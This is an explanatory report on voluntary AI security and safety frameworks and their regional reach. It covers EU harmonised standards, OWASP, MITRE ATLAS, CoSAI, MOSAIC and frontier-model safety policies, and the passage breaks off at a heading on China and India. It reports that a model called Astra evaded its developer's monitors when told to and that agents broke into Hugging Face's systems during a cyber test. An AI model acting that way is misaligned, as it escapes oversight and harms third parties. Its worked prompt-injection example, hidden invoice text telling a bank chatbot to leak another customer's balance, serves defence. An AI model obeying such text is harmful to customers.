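# Industry frameworks for AI security, safety and assurance, and which regions take part in them

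## What voluntary AI frameworks are and how they come to bind

A voluntary AI framework is an organised set of AI risks, practices or protective measures that an organisation may adopt but is not legally required to. Companies, non-profit groups, government agencies and standards bodies publish them. A software firm, a hospital or a bank uses one to work out what could go wrong with an AI system, what to do about it, and how to convince a customer or a regulator that it has done so. Most of the people who write these frameworks work in North America and Europe, but AI users are more spread out. India and Brazil send more visitors to ChatGPT than any country except the United States, according to Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI.

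Voluntary AI frameworks start out as optional, but some later become very hard to refuse. A few terms make it easier to understand how this happens.

### Terms

"Framework" is a broad term for a document from any issuer. A standard is a document agreed through the formal procedure of a recognised standards body. Two such bodies, ISO and IEC, work worldwide and have a joint committee on AI. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts.

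A control is a specific, checkable measure that reduces a risk. For example, letting a chatbot open only the logged-in customer's account is a control that serves the broader aim of protecting customers' data. A tester can check it by logging in as one customer and asking for another's balance.

AI security means protecting AI systems, their data and their users from deliberate attack. AI safety means preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. One system can fail in both ways. For example, a bank might run a chatbot that reads customers' messages and attached documents. An attacker could hide an instruction in a document that makes the chatbot leak another customer's account details, which would be a security failure. The chatbot could also cause harm without an attack, by wrongly telling a customer who is behind on a mortgage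 that payments can pause for six months. If the customer then lost the house, this safety failure would arguably be worse than the leak.

The remedies differ too. The bank guards against attackers by limiting what the chatbot can open and treating every incoming document as suspect. It guards against false answers by testing the chatbot's replies against the bank's actual mortgage terms and passing customers in difficulty to staff. A bank could guard perfectly against attackers and still do nothing about false answers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, lists both "unpredictable model behaviour" and "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" among the risks that the Act addresses.

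Assurance means assessing whether an AI system or its maker is trustworthy and communicating the result to others. It includes audits, certificates and red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Dias interviewed 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa, and most said that few people there use the word "assurance". People speak of "responsible AI", "AI compliance" or "trust and safety" instead. A count based on searches for "assurance" will therefore miss some of this work, especially in poorer regions.

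Certification attests that an organisation meets a standard, and accreditation attests that the certifier is competent. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, and a certifier can audit a company against it. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. Without accreditation, people could judge a certificate only by the certifier's reputation.

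### The path from guidance to obligation

A typical document starts as informal guidance that practitioners publish online. One example is the OWASP AI Exchange, an open catalogue of threats to AI systems and controls against them. If the material proves useful, a standards body may take up the subject. National delegations then comment on drafts and vote, which takes years. Once a standard contains requirements that an auditor can check, certifiers can sell certificates against it.

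Pressure to comply comes last, from outside the standards body. A large buyer can require the certificate in its tender, an insurer can ask for it before offering cover, and a legislature can give legal advantages to those who follow the standard. None of them needs to change the standard's text, but a supplier that ignores it now loses the contract, pays a higher premium or has a harder time with the regulator.

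Many documents never reach the last stage, and some skip a stage. Purchase and insurance conditions are mostly in private contracts, so outsiders can rarely tell how common they are for AI. Legal requirements are public, and the best documented ones are currently European.

### Presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as an example of a high-risk use. An ordinary customer-service chatbot faces lighter duties, mainly transparency. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported that banks would have to disclose their chatbots to customers from August 2026, even though lawmakers were postponing the high-risk rules.

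The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. For instance, a system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act does not specify what level is appropriate for a credit score, who measures it, or on what data. The legislature left such questions to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

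The European Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request that names the legal requirements to cover. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standard. Experts apply to join the committee through their national standards bodies, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Commission officials attend as observers but do not draft. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider whose system conforms to the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must presume that the system meets the matching legal requirements unless they can prove otherwise.

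Article 40 of the Act grants this presumption only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*. An authority can rebut the presumption with evidence. The European Parliament or a member state can also object to a standard after it has been cited, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

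artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* stresses that providers may ignore harmonised standards and interpret the law themselves, with help from legal opinions or industry guides, but that their own interpretation earns no presumption of conformity. If two lenders have equally good credit-scoring systems and one follows a cited standard, a regulator with doubts has to show where that lender's system falls short. The other lender, which devised its own method, has to persuade the regulator that its system complies, even if its method is better. A small firm with no legal department will readily choose to follow the standard, so in practice the voluntary standard becomes the default reading of the law.

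International recognition alone does not earn a standard this status, as ISO/IEC 42001 shows. European standards bodies can adopt international standards whole, and the Commission says it prefers to rely on them. But it found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so it asked for a new European text. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes that text, EN 18286, as the first standard in support of the Act. A company can show its customers an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the certificate does not give it a presumption of conformity under EU law.

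The timetable has slipped repeatedly. The dates below come from the amending regulation; Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation; and *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, last updated on 21 October 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests standards for high-risk AI systems |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
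| August 2025 | They miss the extended deadline |
| 12 July 2026 | They adopt EN 18286, on quality management |
| 27 July 2026 | The regulation postponing the high-risk rules enters into force |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 takes effect as a harmonised standard |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for high-risk uses such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

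The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. EN 18286 covers one of them, quality management, and standards for the other nine were still in development in October 2026. A lender can therefore now gain a presumption of conformity for its quality management, but not for the accuracy of its scoring or its security against attack. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. It points their makers to a Code of Practice, which helps them comply but confers no presumption.

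The rules for uses such as credit scoring were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the legislature postponed them by sixteen months. The reasons given in the amending regulation include late standards and national authorities that were not yet in place. The delay is good evidence of how much weight these standards carry, because a law with penalties was held up partly by a committee's unfinished work on documents that nobody is obliged to follow.

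Compliance with one law can also count as compliance with another. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, a high-risk AI system that meets that law's essential cybersecurity requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the maker's declaration covers them. The first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. People who write standards for ordinary software may therefore influence what counts as a secure AI system.

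### Growth from 2023 to 2026

In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued its AI Risk Management Framework, and ISO/IEC 42001 followed in December. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and that November a group of governments launched an international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists 44 published standards from the ISO/IEC committee on AI and 48 in development as of July 2026. For the European committee, it lists 18 published and 35 in development. The major ISO/IEC texts of 2022 dealt with terminology and basic concepts, while the drafts of 2026 dealt with logging, testing, human oversight and incident reporting, areas where a standard can dictate engineers' daily work.

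### What "Global South" covers

Discussions of who writes these documents often use the term "Global South" for developing and emerging economies, though sources define the group differently. Dias follows the International Monetary Fund's classification and defends the term, despite its negative connotation for some, because it groups countries with similar development problems and because many of their governments use it. Dias also warns that these countries differ widely. China, which the IMF classifies as developing, has 15 percent of the world's clusters of the processors used for AI, while most other countries in that category have none.

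A figure for Global South participation means little unless its source specifies which list of countries it uses. Singapore is an example. The IMF classes it as an advanced economy, and it is richer per head than most of Europe, but it also belongs to the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries at the United Nations. Singapore and Kenya were both among the ten founding members of the network of AI safety institutes. One 2026 source counts Singapore as part of the Global South, while another counts Kenya as the only developing country in the network. Neither is wrong, but the first way of counting gives the Global South two seats and the second gives it one.

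### Who holds the pen

Article 40 of the Act directs participants in standardisation to ensure "a balanced representation of interests". This means a balance between kinds of stakeholder, such as large companies, small ones and civil society. The article sets no requirement about where in the world they come from. Even this balance is hard to verify. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting of AI standards. The European Commission replied that standardisation is a "private, independently operating activity". It had earlier told the group that the responsible department held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency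 around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

A lender in Nairobi that wants to offer credit scoring in the EU will have to meet the same requirements as one in Paris, and following the same standards will be the easiest way to meet them. The Paris lender can send an expert to the European drafting committee through the French standards body, but Kenya's standards body has no such place there. This may not disadvantage the Nairobi lender, since competent engineers anywhere might have written much the same clauses. But Kenyan engineers might also have worried about different failures and asked for different controls.

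## Security frameworks: how threats and controls are catalogued

Security teams usually identify threats to an AI system by going through a catalogue of known attacks and deciding which ones apply and what to do about each. They can also consider attacks that are not in the catalogue, but nothing prompts them to, and an auditor using the same catalogue will not ask about those attacks. Who can add and approve entries therefore affects which attacks teams and auditors consider.

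### The main catalogues

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit community best known for its lists of common flaws in web software. Rob van der Veer, a security specialist in the Netherlands, founded its AI Exchange in 2022. The Exchange is a single reference work, 383 pages long in November 2026 by its own count. It is arranged by threat, with controls listed for each. Each control has an entry explaining its purpose, when it applies, how to implement it, how much risk it removes and where it falls short.

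Anyone can propose a change to the Exchange through GitHub or apply to become an author, though the project screens applicants. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* puts the authors' group at more than 170 people, while the public list names 83 contributors from 25 countries. Taking part is free, and the project waives copyright, so anyone may copy the text without asking. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Exchange Charter* limits the scope to threats to AI systems. A bank chatbot giving a customer false mortgage advice is largely outside that scope unless an attacker caused it.

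OWASP's GenAI Security Project publishes the better-known Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of risks in software built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The project says it checked experts' rankings for the 2026 edition against thousands of real incidents (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026). Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security firm that backs the list, said the experts' rankings and the incident data matched most clearly on "excessive agency", which means giving an AI system more access or power than its task needs. That risk is now in third place. Incident data helps check experts' judgments, but it covers only incidents that somebody noticed and recorded.

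Some of the project's working groups hold open meetings, and companies can pay to become sponsors. The project claims more than 30,000 members, but these are LinkedIn members, so the figure is a better guide to how many people follow the project than to how many write its documents. The AI Exchange describes the Top 10 as a deliberately incomplete tool for raising awareness. For audits, it refers readers to OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard, a checklist with three levels of verification.

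MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, organises its ATLAS catalogue by attacker technique, meaning one way for an attacker to reach a goal such as gaining access or stealing data. MITRE links techniques to countermeasures and publishes case studies of how attackers combined techniques. The catalogue suits investigators and red teams, who can record an attack as a sequence of techniques. ATLAS is free to use. Outsiders can submit techniques and case studies, and MITRE's staff decide what to publish.

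Google published its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023. Its Risk Map follows the development of an AI system from training data to finished application, showing where each risk enters and which controls address it. In July 2024 Google and 13 other founding members, including Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) (Adkins and Venables, *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*, 2024). In September 2025 Google donated SAIF data, including the Risk Map, to the coalition, which committed to keeping the map up to date (CoSAI, 2025). The coalition had more than 40 partner organisations by the time Meta joined in February 2026 (OASIS Open, *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor*, 2026).

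Anyone who signs a contributor agreement may contribute to CoSAI's work for free, whether or not their employer is a sponsor. Official publications need the approval of the governing board, where each sponsor has one vote, according to CoSAI's *Mission and Scope*. The only other vote belongs to the representative of the technical steering committee, which advises the board. In March 2025 the board invited OWASP to become the first non-sponsor on that committee (van der Veer, 2025, *CosAI welcomes OWASP!*). The Cloud Security Alliance, whose AI Controls Matrix is a catalogue of controls, and the AI Alliance have since joined it too (CoSAI, 2026). Committee membership lets these groups shape the technical work but doesn't give each of them a vote on whether to publish it.

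NIST, the US government's standards agency, mostly describes outcomes organisations should achieve. Its Cyber AI Profile, still in preparation in spring 2026, applies the outcomes in its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST published a preliminary draft, held a workshop in January 2026 and invited comments. It then announced three online working sessions, starting in April, to discuss revisions. Commenting is free, and NIST staff decide the final text.

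| Catalogue | Unit | Who decides on the text | What taking part requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP AI Exchange | Threat and its controls | Project editors | Nothing to propose a change; screening to become an author |
| OWASP Top 10 | Ranked risk | Project team | Nothing to join open meetings |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacker's technique | MITRE staff | Nothing to submit a technique or case study |
| CoSAI Risk Map | Risk tied to a part of the system | Board of sponsors, for official publications | A signed agreement to contribute; sponsorship for a board vote |
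| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Security outcome | NIST staff | Nothing to comment |

### Prompt injection, from threat to evidence

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone inserts instructions into the text an AI system reads to make it act against its operator's intentions. It works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and everyone else's text as one stream of words and cannot reliably distinguish between them. The draft EU standard on AI cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, distinguishes direct prompt injection, where the attacker gives the instructions to the system in conversation, from indirect prompt injection, where the attacker hides them in data the system will process later, such as a document or web page.

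Suppose an attacker emails a bank customer a fake invoice with a line of invisible text. The customer uploads the invoice to the bank's chatbot and asks whether it looks genuine. The hidden line is an instruction to look up another customer's balance and send it to an outside address.

The AI Exchange lists prompt injection under "input threats", which are attacks made through the input to a running system. The bank's engineer could choose from several controls, such as filtering the model's input and output, limiting how often each user can query it, requiring human approval for risky actions, and restricting what the model can access. A PDF edition hosted by EXIN describes "seven layers" of protection.

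Some of these controls would help more than others. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* calculates that an attack needing 10,000 attempts would take about a week at one attempt per minute, which gives the bank time to notice. But a rate limit does nothing against an invoice that works the first time. Filters may catch the hidden line, but they will miss some others. Apostol Vassilev, who works on AI security at NIST, said that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts (Goldman, *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount*, 2026). The most dependable control is probably restricting the chatbot to the logged-in customer's account, because even if the invoice fools the chatbot, the chatbot can't access the other customer's balance.

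The bank also needs evidence that the restriction works. The AI Exchange recommends logging every action the model attempts, including the data it requested, whose authority it acted under and whether the software allowed it. The log should be stored where the model cannot alter it. It should also record the model's version and settings, because the same input can produce different outputs on different days. An auditor could then upload a test invoice and check the log for an entry showing that the bank's software blocked the chatbot's request for the balance.

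Under the draft EU standard, the provider first documents the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, and then chooses "measures" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve or control attacks. The draft uses "control" only for measures that limit or contain the consequences of an attack, whereas the AI Exchange calls every countermeasure a control.

| | OWASP AI Exchange | prEN 18282 |
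|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in the invoice | Prompt injection, an input threat | Indirect prompt injection, an attack |
| Filter on uploaded documents | Control | Measure that prevents or detects |
| Limit on which accounts the chatbot can open | Control | Measure that limits consequences, so also a "control" |
| Evidence | Mainly logs and test results | Test results judged against acceptance criteria, and technical documentation |

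If a regulator asked the bank for a list of its controls, one engineer might therefore include the filter and another leave it out, and each could cite a respected document. The draft's own terms also overlap. It defines data poisoning to include tampering with data that a system retrieves while running, so a malicious page planted in the bank's help database would seem to count as both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. How the attack is classified could matter, because the draft has about two pages of measures against data poisoning and only about one for all the threats specific to generative AI.

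If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft also allows a provider to use another, with a justification in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible because defences change quickly, but it makes the provider's own argument part of the evidence.

### From open text to formal standards

The AI Exchange's charter says its aim is "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards". As an official liaison partner, the project can submit text and comments to the committees that write formal standards. EU member states also elected its founder, van der Veer, co-editor of the European security standard.

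When CEN and CENELEC circulate a draft for public enquiry, countries can vote and comment, but liaison organisations can only comment, as the blogger adamleonsmith explained for a related standard in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The votes belong to the standards bodies of 34 countries, nearly all of them European. People elsewhere can contribute indirectly through the Exchange. It credits contributors in Nigeria and the United States, among other countries, with reviewing the EU standard in summer 2026, although neither country has a vote.

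The project says that it contributed 70 pages to the European draft and another 70 to ISO/IEC 27090, the international standard on threats to AI systems. It is hard to establish how much of this text survived or what it changed. The European draft is only about 55 pages long, so the committee must have condensed or dropped a good part of what it received. Some material may also have reached the European draft through ISO/IEC 27090, since the European draft adapts its definitions of data poisoning and model theft from a draft of that standard.

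Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, and ISO/IEC (2026) published the standard on 14 October 2026. It covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including prompt injection, with about a page on each, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*. The standard contains guidance, not requirements, so companies cannot be certified against it, whereas they can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001.

ISO27001security criticises the standard for largely disregarding accidents such as bugs and design flaws. The description is fair, but the objection is weak because the standard is about deliberate attacks. Its more serious complaint is that the standard covers attacks that concern the owner of an AI system but omits those in which someone uses AI to harm users or third parties. For example, the standard includes advice that a bank could use to protect its chatbot, but it does not cover scammers who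 use a cloned voice to deceive a customer.

The European standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft. It supports Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. CEN and CENELEC sent it out for enquiry in May 2026, and DIN (2026), the German standards body, took public comments until 15 July. A standards catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date, but comments can still change the text. Until the European Commission cites a finished version, following it does not give a presumption of conformity.

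Anyone can read the AI Exchange for free, but the formal documents that draw on it cost money. DIN charges at least 149.80 euros for the European draft and listed the final draft of the ISO/IEC standard at 233.60 euros or more.

ETSI, Europe's standards body for telecommunications, had published another formal standard, EN 304 223, before either of these, in January 2026. It sets out 13 principles across five phases of an AI system's life and also addresses indirect prompt injection, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*.

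### MOSAIC

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a US security training organisation, said that defenders had complained for two years of conflicting guidance. Students who asked which framework to follow got different answers from sources they respected. The complaint is plausible, given the two meanings of "control", but there is little evidence that conflicting guidance causes harm. SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) states that the cost of fragmentation "shows up as real incidents", yet the survey figures it cites are about missing skills. In that survey, 27 percent of organisations linked breaches to gaps in their teams' capabilities. It is unclear whether better-aligned documents would have closed those gaps.

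Some one-to-one comparisons already existed. For example, OASIS Open reported that a CoSAI paper had looked for gaps in SAIF, ATLAS and the AI Exchange. On 21 April 2026, the AI Exchange and SANS brought a larger group together in Arlington, near Washington. The invitation-only meeting followed Chatham House rules, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. In one afternoon, the group agreed to coordinate as MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination).

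CIS's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) names eight founding members:

- Berryville Institute of Machine Learning
- Center for Internet Security (CIS)
- Cloud Security Alliance
- CoSAI
- NIST
- OWASP AI Exchange
- OWASP GenAI Security Project
- SANS Institute

All eight founders of MOSAIC are American organisations or projects of American organisations, although many of their contributors live elsewhere. Two belong to OWASP, which, like the Cloud Security Alliance, also has a seat on CoSAI's steering committee. MITRE, ETSI and ISO/IEC are not among the founders. According to MOSAIC's site, representatives of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, also attended the meeting, along with journalists and people from the Aspen Institute, universities and government.

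The founders promised open membership for "any mature initiative working seriously on AI security" but did not define "mature". MOSAIC's *Roadmap* postpones admitting new members until the group agrees on principles for growth. It also set a target of 1 August 2026 for the founding institutions to approve a charter, because the first commitments were personal rather than institutional. In June 2026 the site listed only the eight founders, and MOSAIC does not appear to have announced a ninth member since. According to OWASP's *MOSAIC* project page, outsiders can read the material, join discussions and make suggestions on GitHub.

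The group's most concrete product so far is a shared taxonomy, which the AI Exchange introduced using an older tool called OpenCRE. OpenCRE lists common requirements and links each one to the matching passages in different standards. For example, the Exchange's entry on monitoring AI use refers to two controls in ISO 27002, a general security standard, and to a clause of ISO/IEC 42001. The entry adds that ISO 27002 does not explain which patterns of AI attack to look for. Such links save readers time and expose gaps, but they do not resolve differences in what words mean, so MOSAIC also plans to agree on definitions of basic terms such as "safety", "security" and "risk".

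Some disagreements concern measurement, not just vocabulary. Gary McGraw of the Berryville Institute told the Arlington meeting that current benchmarks tend to measure how well AI performs security tasks rather than how secure the AI itself is. A common glossary is of limited help if experts have not agreed on how to measure an AI system's security.

MOSAIC aims to reduce competition between frameworks, but it has no power to make its members change their documents. In *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP*, a message to OWASP's board, van der Veer (2026) described it as a lightweight platform that might end up as little more than a map of initiatives, or might achieve "one voice" for the field. He also asked the board to speed up the project's GitHub page so that no other member would start one first, and called this "OWASP's window of opportunity". There was evidently some competition over who would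 host the project.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance and SAFE

On 27 July 2026, three months after the Arlington meeting, the chipmaker Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. Its first members included Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Elastic. Hugging Face, HPE, IBM and Red Hat contributed technology, and Cisco also takes part. Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and Cisco had all been founding members of CoSAI two years earlier.

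The alliance mainly builds open-source security tools that companies can inspect and run on their own machines. *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* (Kerravala, 2026) illustrates the case for such tools with a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators could not use closed AI tools for the forensic work, so they analysed more than 17,000 actions with an open model on their own infrastructure.

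On 2 September the Linux Foundation, a US non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it had taken over governance of the Open Secure AI Alliance, as THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) reported. This puts the alliance's governance outside any one vendor, though the companies that supply most of the code will probably still have a large say in what it builds.

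The alliance's closest equivalent to a catalogue is SAFE, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, which the Linux Foundation published for comment in August. Under the proposal, organisations would confidentially report AI incidents and near misses. Reviewers would warn those affected, look for recurring failures, and recommend controls, tests and detection rules to address them. If an AI agent strayed into a real system during a test, they might advise blocking outgoing connections by default and stopping the agent automatically whenever its permitted scope was unclear.

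SAFE's proposed members include AI developers, their business customers, cloud providers, independent researchers, operators of critical infrastructure, governments and standards bodies. Starting from incidents could correct experts' blind spots, but only for the organisations that file reports. If a small lender has never heard of the alliance, its chatbot's failures will not be in the data, and nobody will write a control for them.

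## Safety frameworks for the most capable models

A bank can limit what its chatbot can access, but the company that trained the underlying model largely determines what the model can do. Some AI developers have written frameworks for their own "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose models currently available. The frameworks address rare but enormous harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and set conditions for releasing a model or continuing to train it. In most cases, the company itself judges whether it has met those conditions.

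### How a company framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because in 2026 a model reached its top threshold for the first time.

OpenAI starts by deciding which dangerous capabilities to track. A capability qualifies only if tests can measure it and it could plausibly lead to severe harm. The harm must also be new, meaning that people could not have caused it with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The three areas that currently qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

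Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. For cyberattacks they are roughly as follows:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out a novel attack on such targets from a general goal |
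| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model during development and add safeguards against misuse before release | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard |

OpenAI runs automated tests on each new frontier model, using a version that almost never refuses so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. It treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out. If a score passes a preset level, the company can order a closer study, such as testing by expert red teams.

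OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results and judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside evaluators may contribute evidence but don't have a vote.

### The first model to reach Critical

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

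The evidence grew stronger over the following weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100 percent on a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed ones. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later, at first limiting its most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers.

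The framework seems to have affected what OpenAI did. A threshold written 16 months earlier helped to delay a valuable product. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring, one of the added safeguards, used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. In a test of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor.

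It is harder to say whether OpenAI obeyed its own halt rule. It stopped some work on Astra and continued the rest under tighter controls. On 28 August, four days before it rated the model Critical, it restarted a large training run for future versions. This arguably complies with the rule, which lets development resume once OpenAI has specified safeguards it considers adequate. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it was still promising to do so. OpenAI also slowed down because of an accident. It paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber test.

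OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at respecting security limits, but also better at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable and released the model, though others could reasonably have waited longer given the same results.

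### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also allows Google to consider what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. Google argues that some measures protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them.

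Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policy committed it to pausing development if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development.

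That reasoning is coherent, though it also suits a company that does not want to fall behind. Firstpost reported that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Companies can also change their promises quickly. METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps an index called *Published company policies*, which lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

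Legislation may make some of these promises harder to withdraw. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document that matches its practices to California's law on frontier AI and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Company frameworks are therefore starting to move from guidance to obligation, at least in places with the power to regulate these firms.

### The Seoul commitments

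At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

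The Frontier AI Safety Commitments let each signatory choose its own thresholds and set no penalty for breaking a commitment. A company that breaks one mainly risks damage to its reputation, and only if the breach is noticed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 20 signatories, including four that joined later. The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), last recorded additions on 7 February 2025.

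The table combines the signatories with the publication record in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* as of December 2025. Some companies in the last column may have published a framework since then.

| Home country | Had published a framework | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI |
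| South Korea | Naver | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | None |
| France | None | Mistral AI |

IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR did not count either as a framework for severe risks. Eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had therefore missed the deadline by about ten months.

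Eleven of the signatories are American. Five, all Chinese or Emirati, come from economies that the International Monetary Fund classifies as emerging or developing. None of the signatories is from Africa, Latin America or India.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association founded in 2023, works on best practices, supports safety research and helps its members share information about threats. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, member firms fund the association through fees, and their representatives make up its board. The Forum could presumably refuse or expel a careless company, but the company's peers would make that decision.

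The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page listed six members in June 2025, all American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A copy of the page that Longterm Wiki's *Frontier Model Forum* recorded in March 2026 listed the same six, and the news list on the Forum's site in September 2026 showed no new member since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

Applicants need to show that they can build or deploy frontier models. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least a year, so a developer several months behind the leaders could qualify on capability. Applicants also need a proven commitment to safety, and existing members have considerable discretion in judging it.

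### Reporting under the Hiroshima process

In 2023 the G7, a group of large advanced economies, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima process. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they identify risks, test their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

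Companies promise less under this framework than at Seoul, since they describe their practices but do not have to set a point at which they would stop. Taking part is voluntary, and a company with weak practices risks little beyond criticism from readers. But the range of participants is wider. About 20 organisations reported in the first round in April 2025, including some that do not build frontier models. Japanese and American companies were the largest groups.

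### Commitments in China and India

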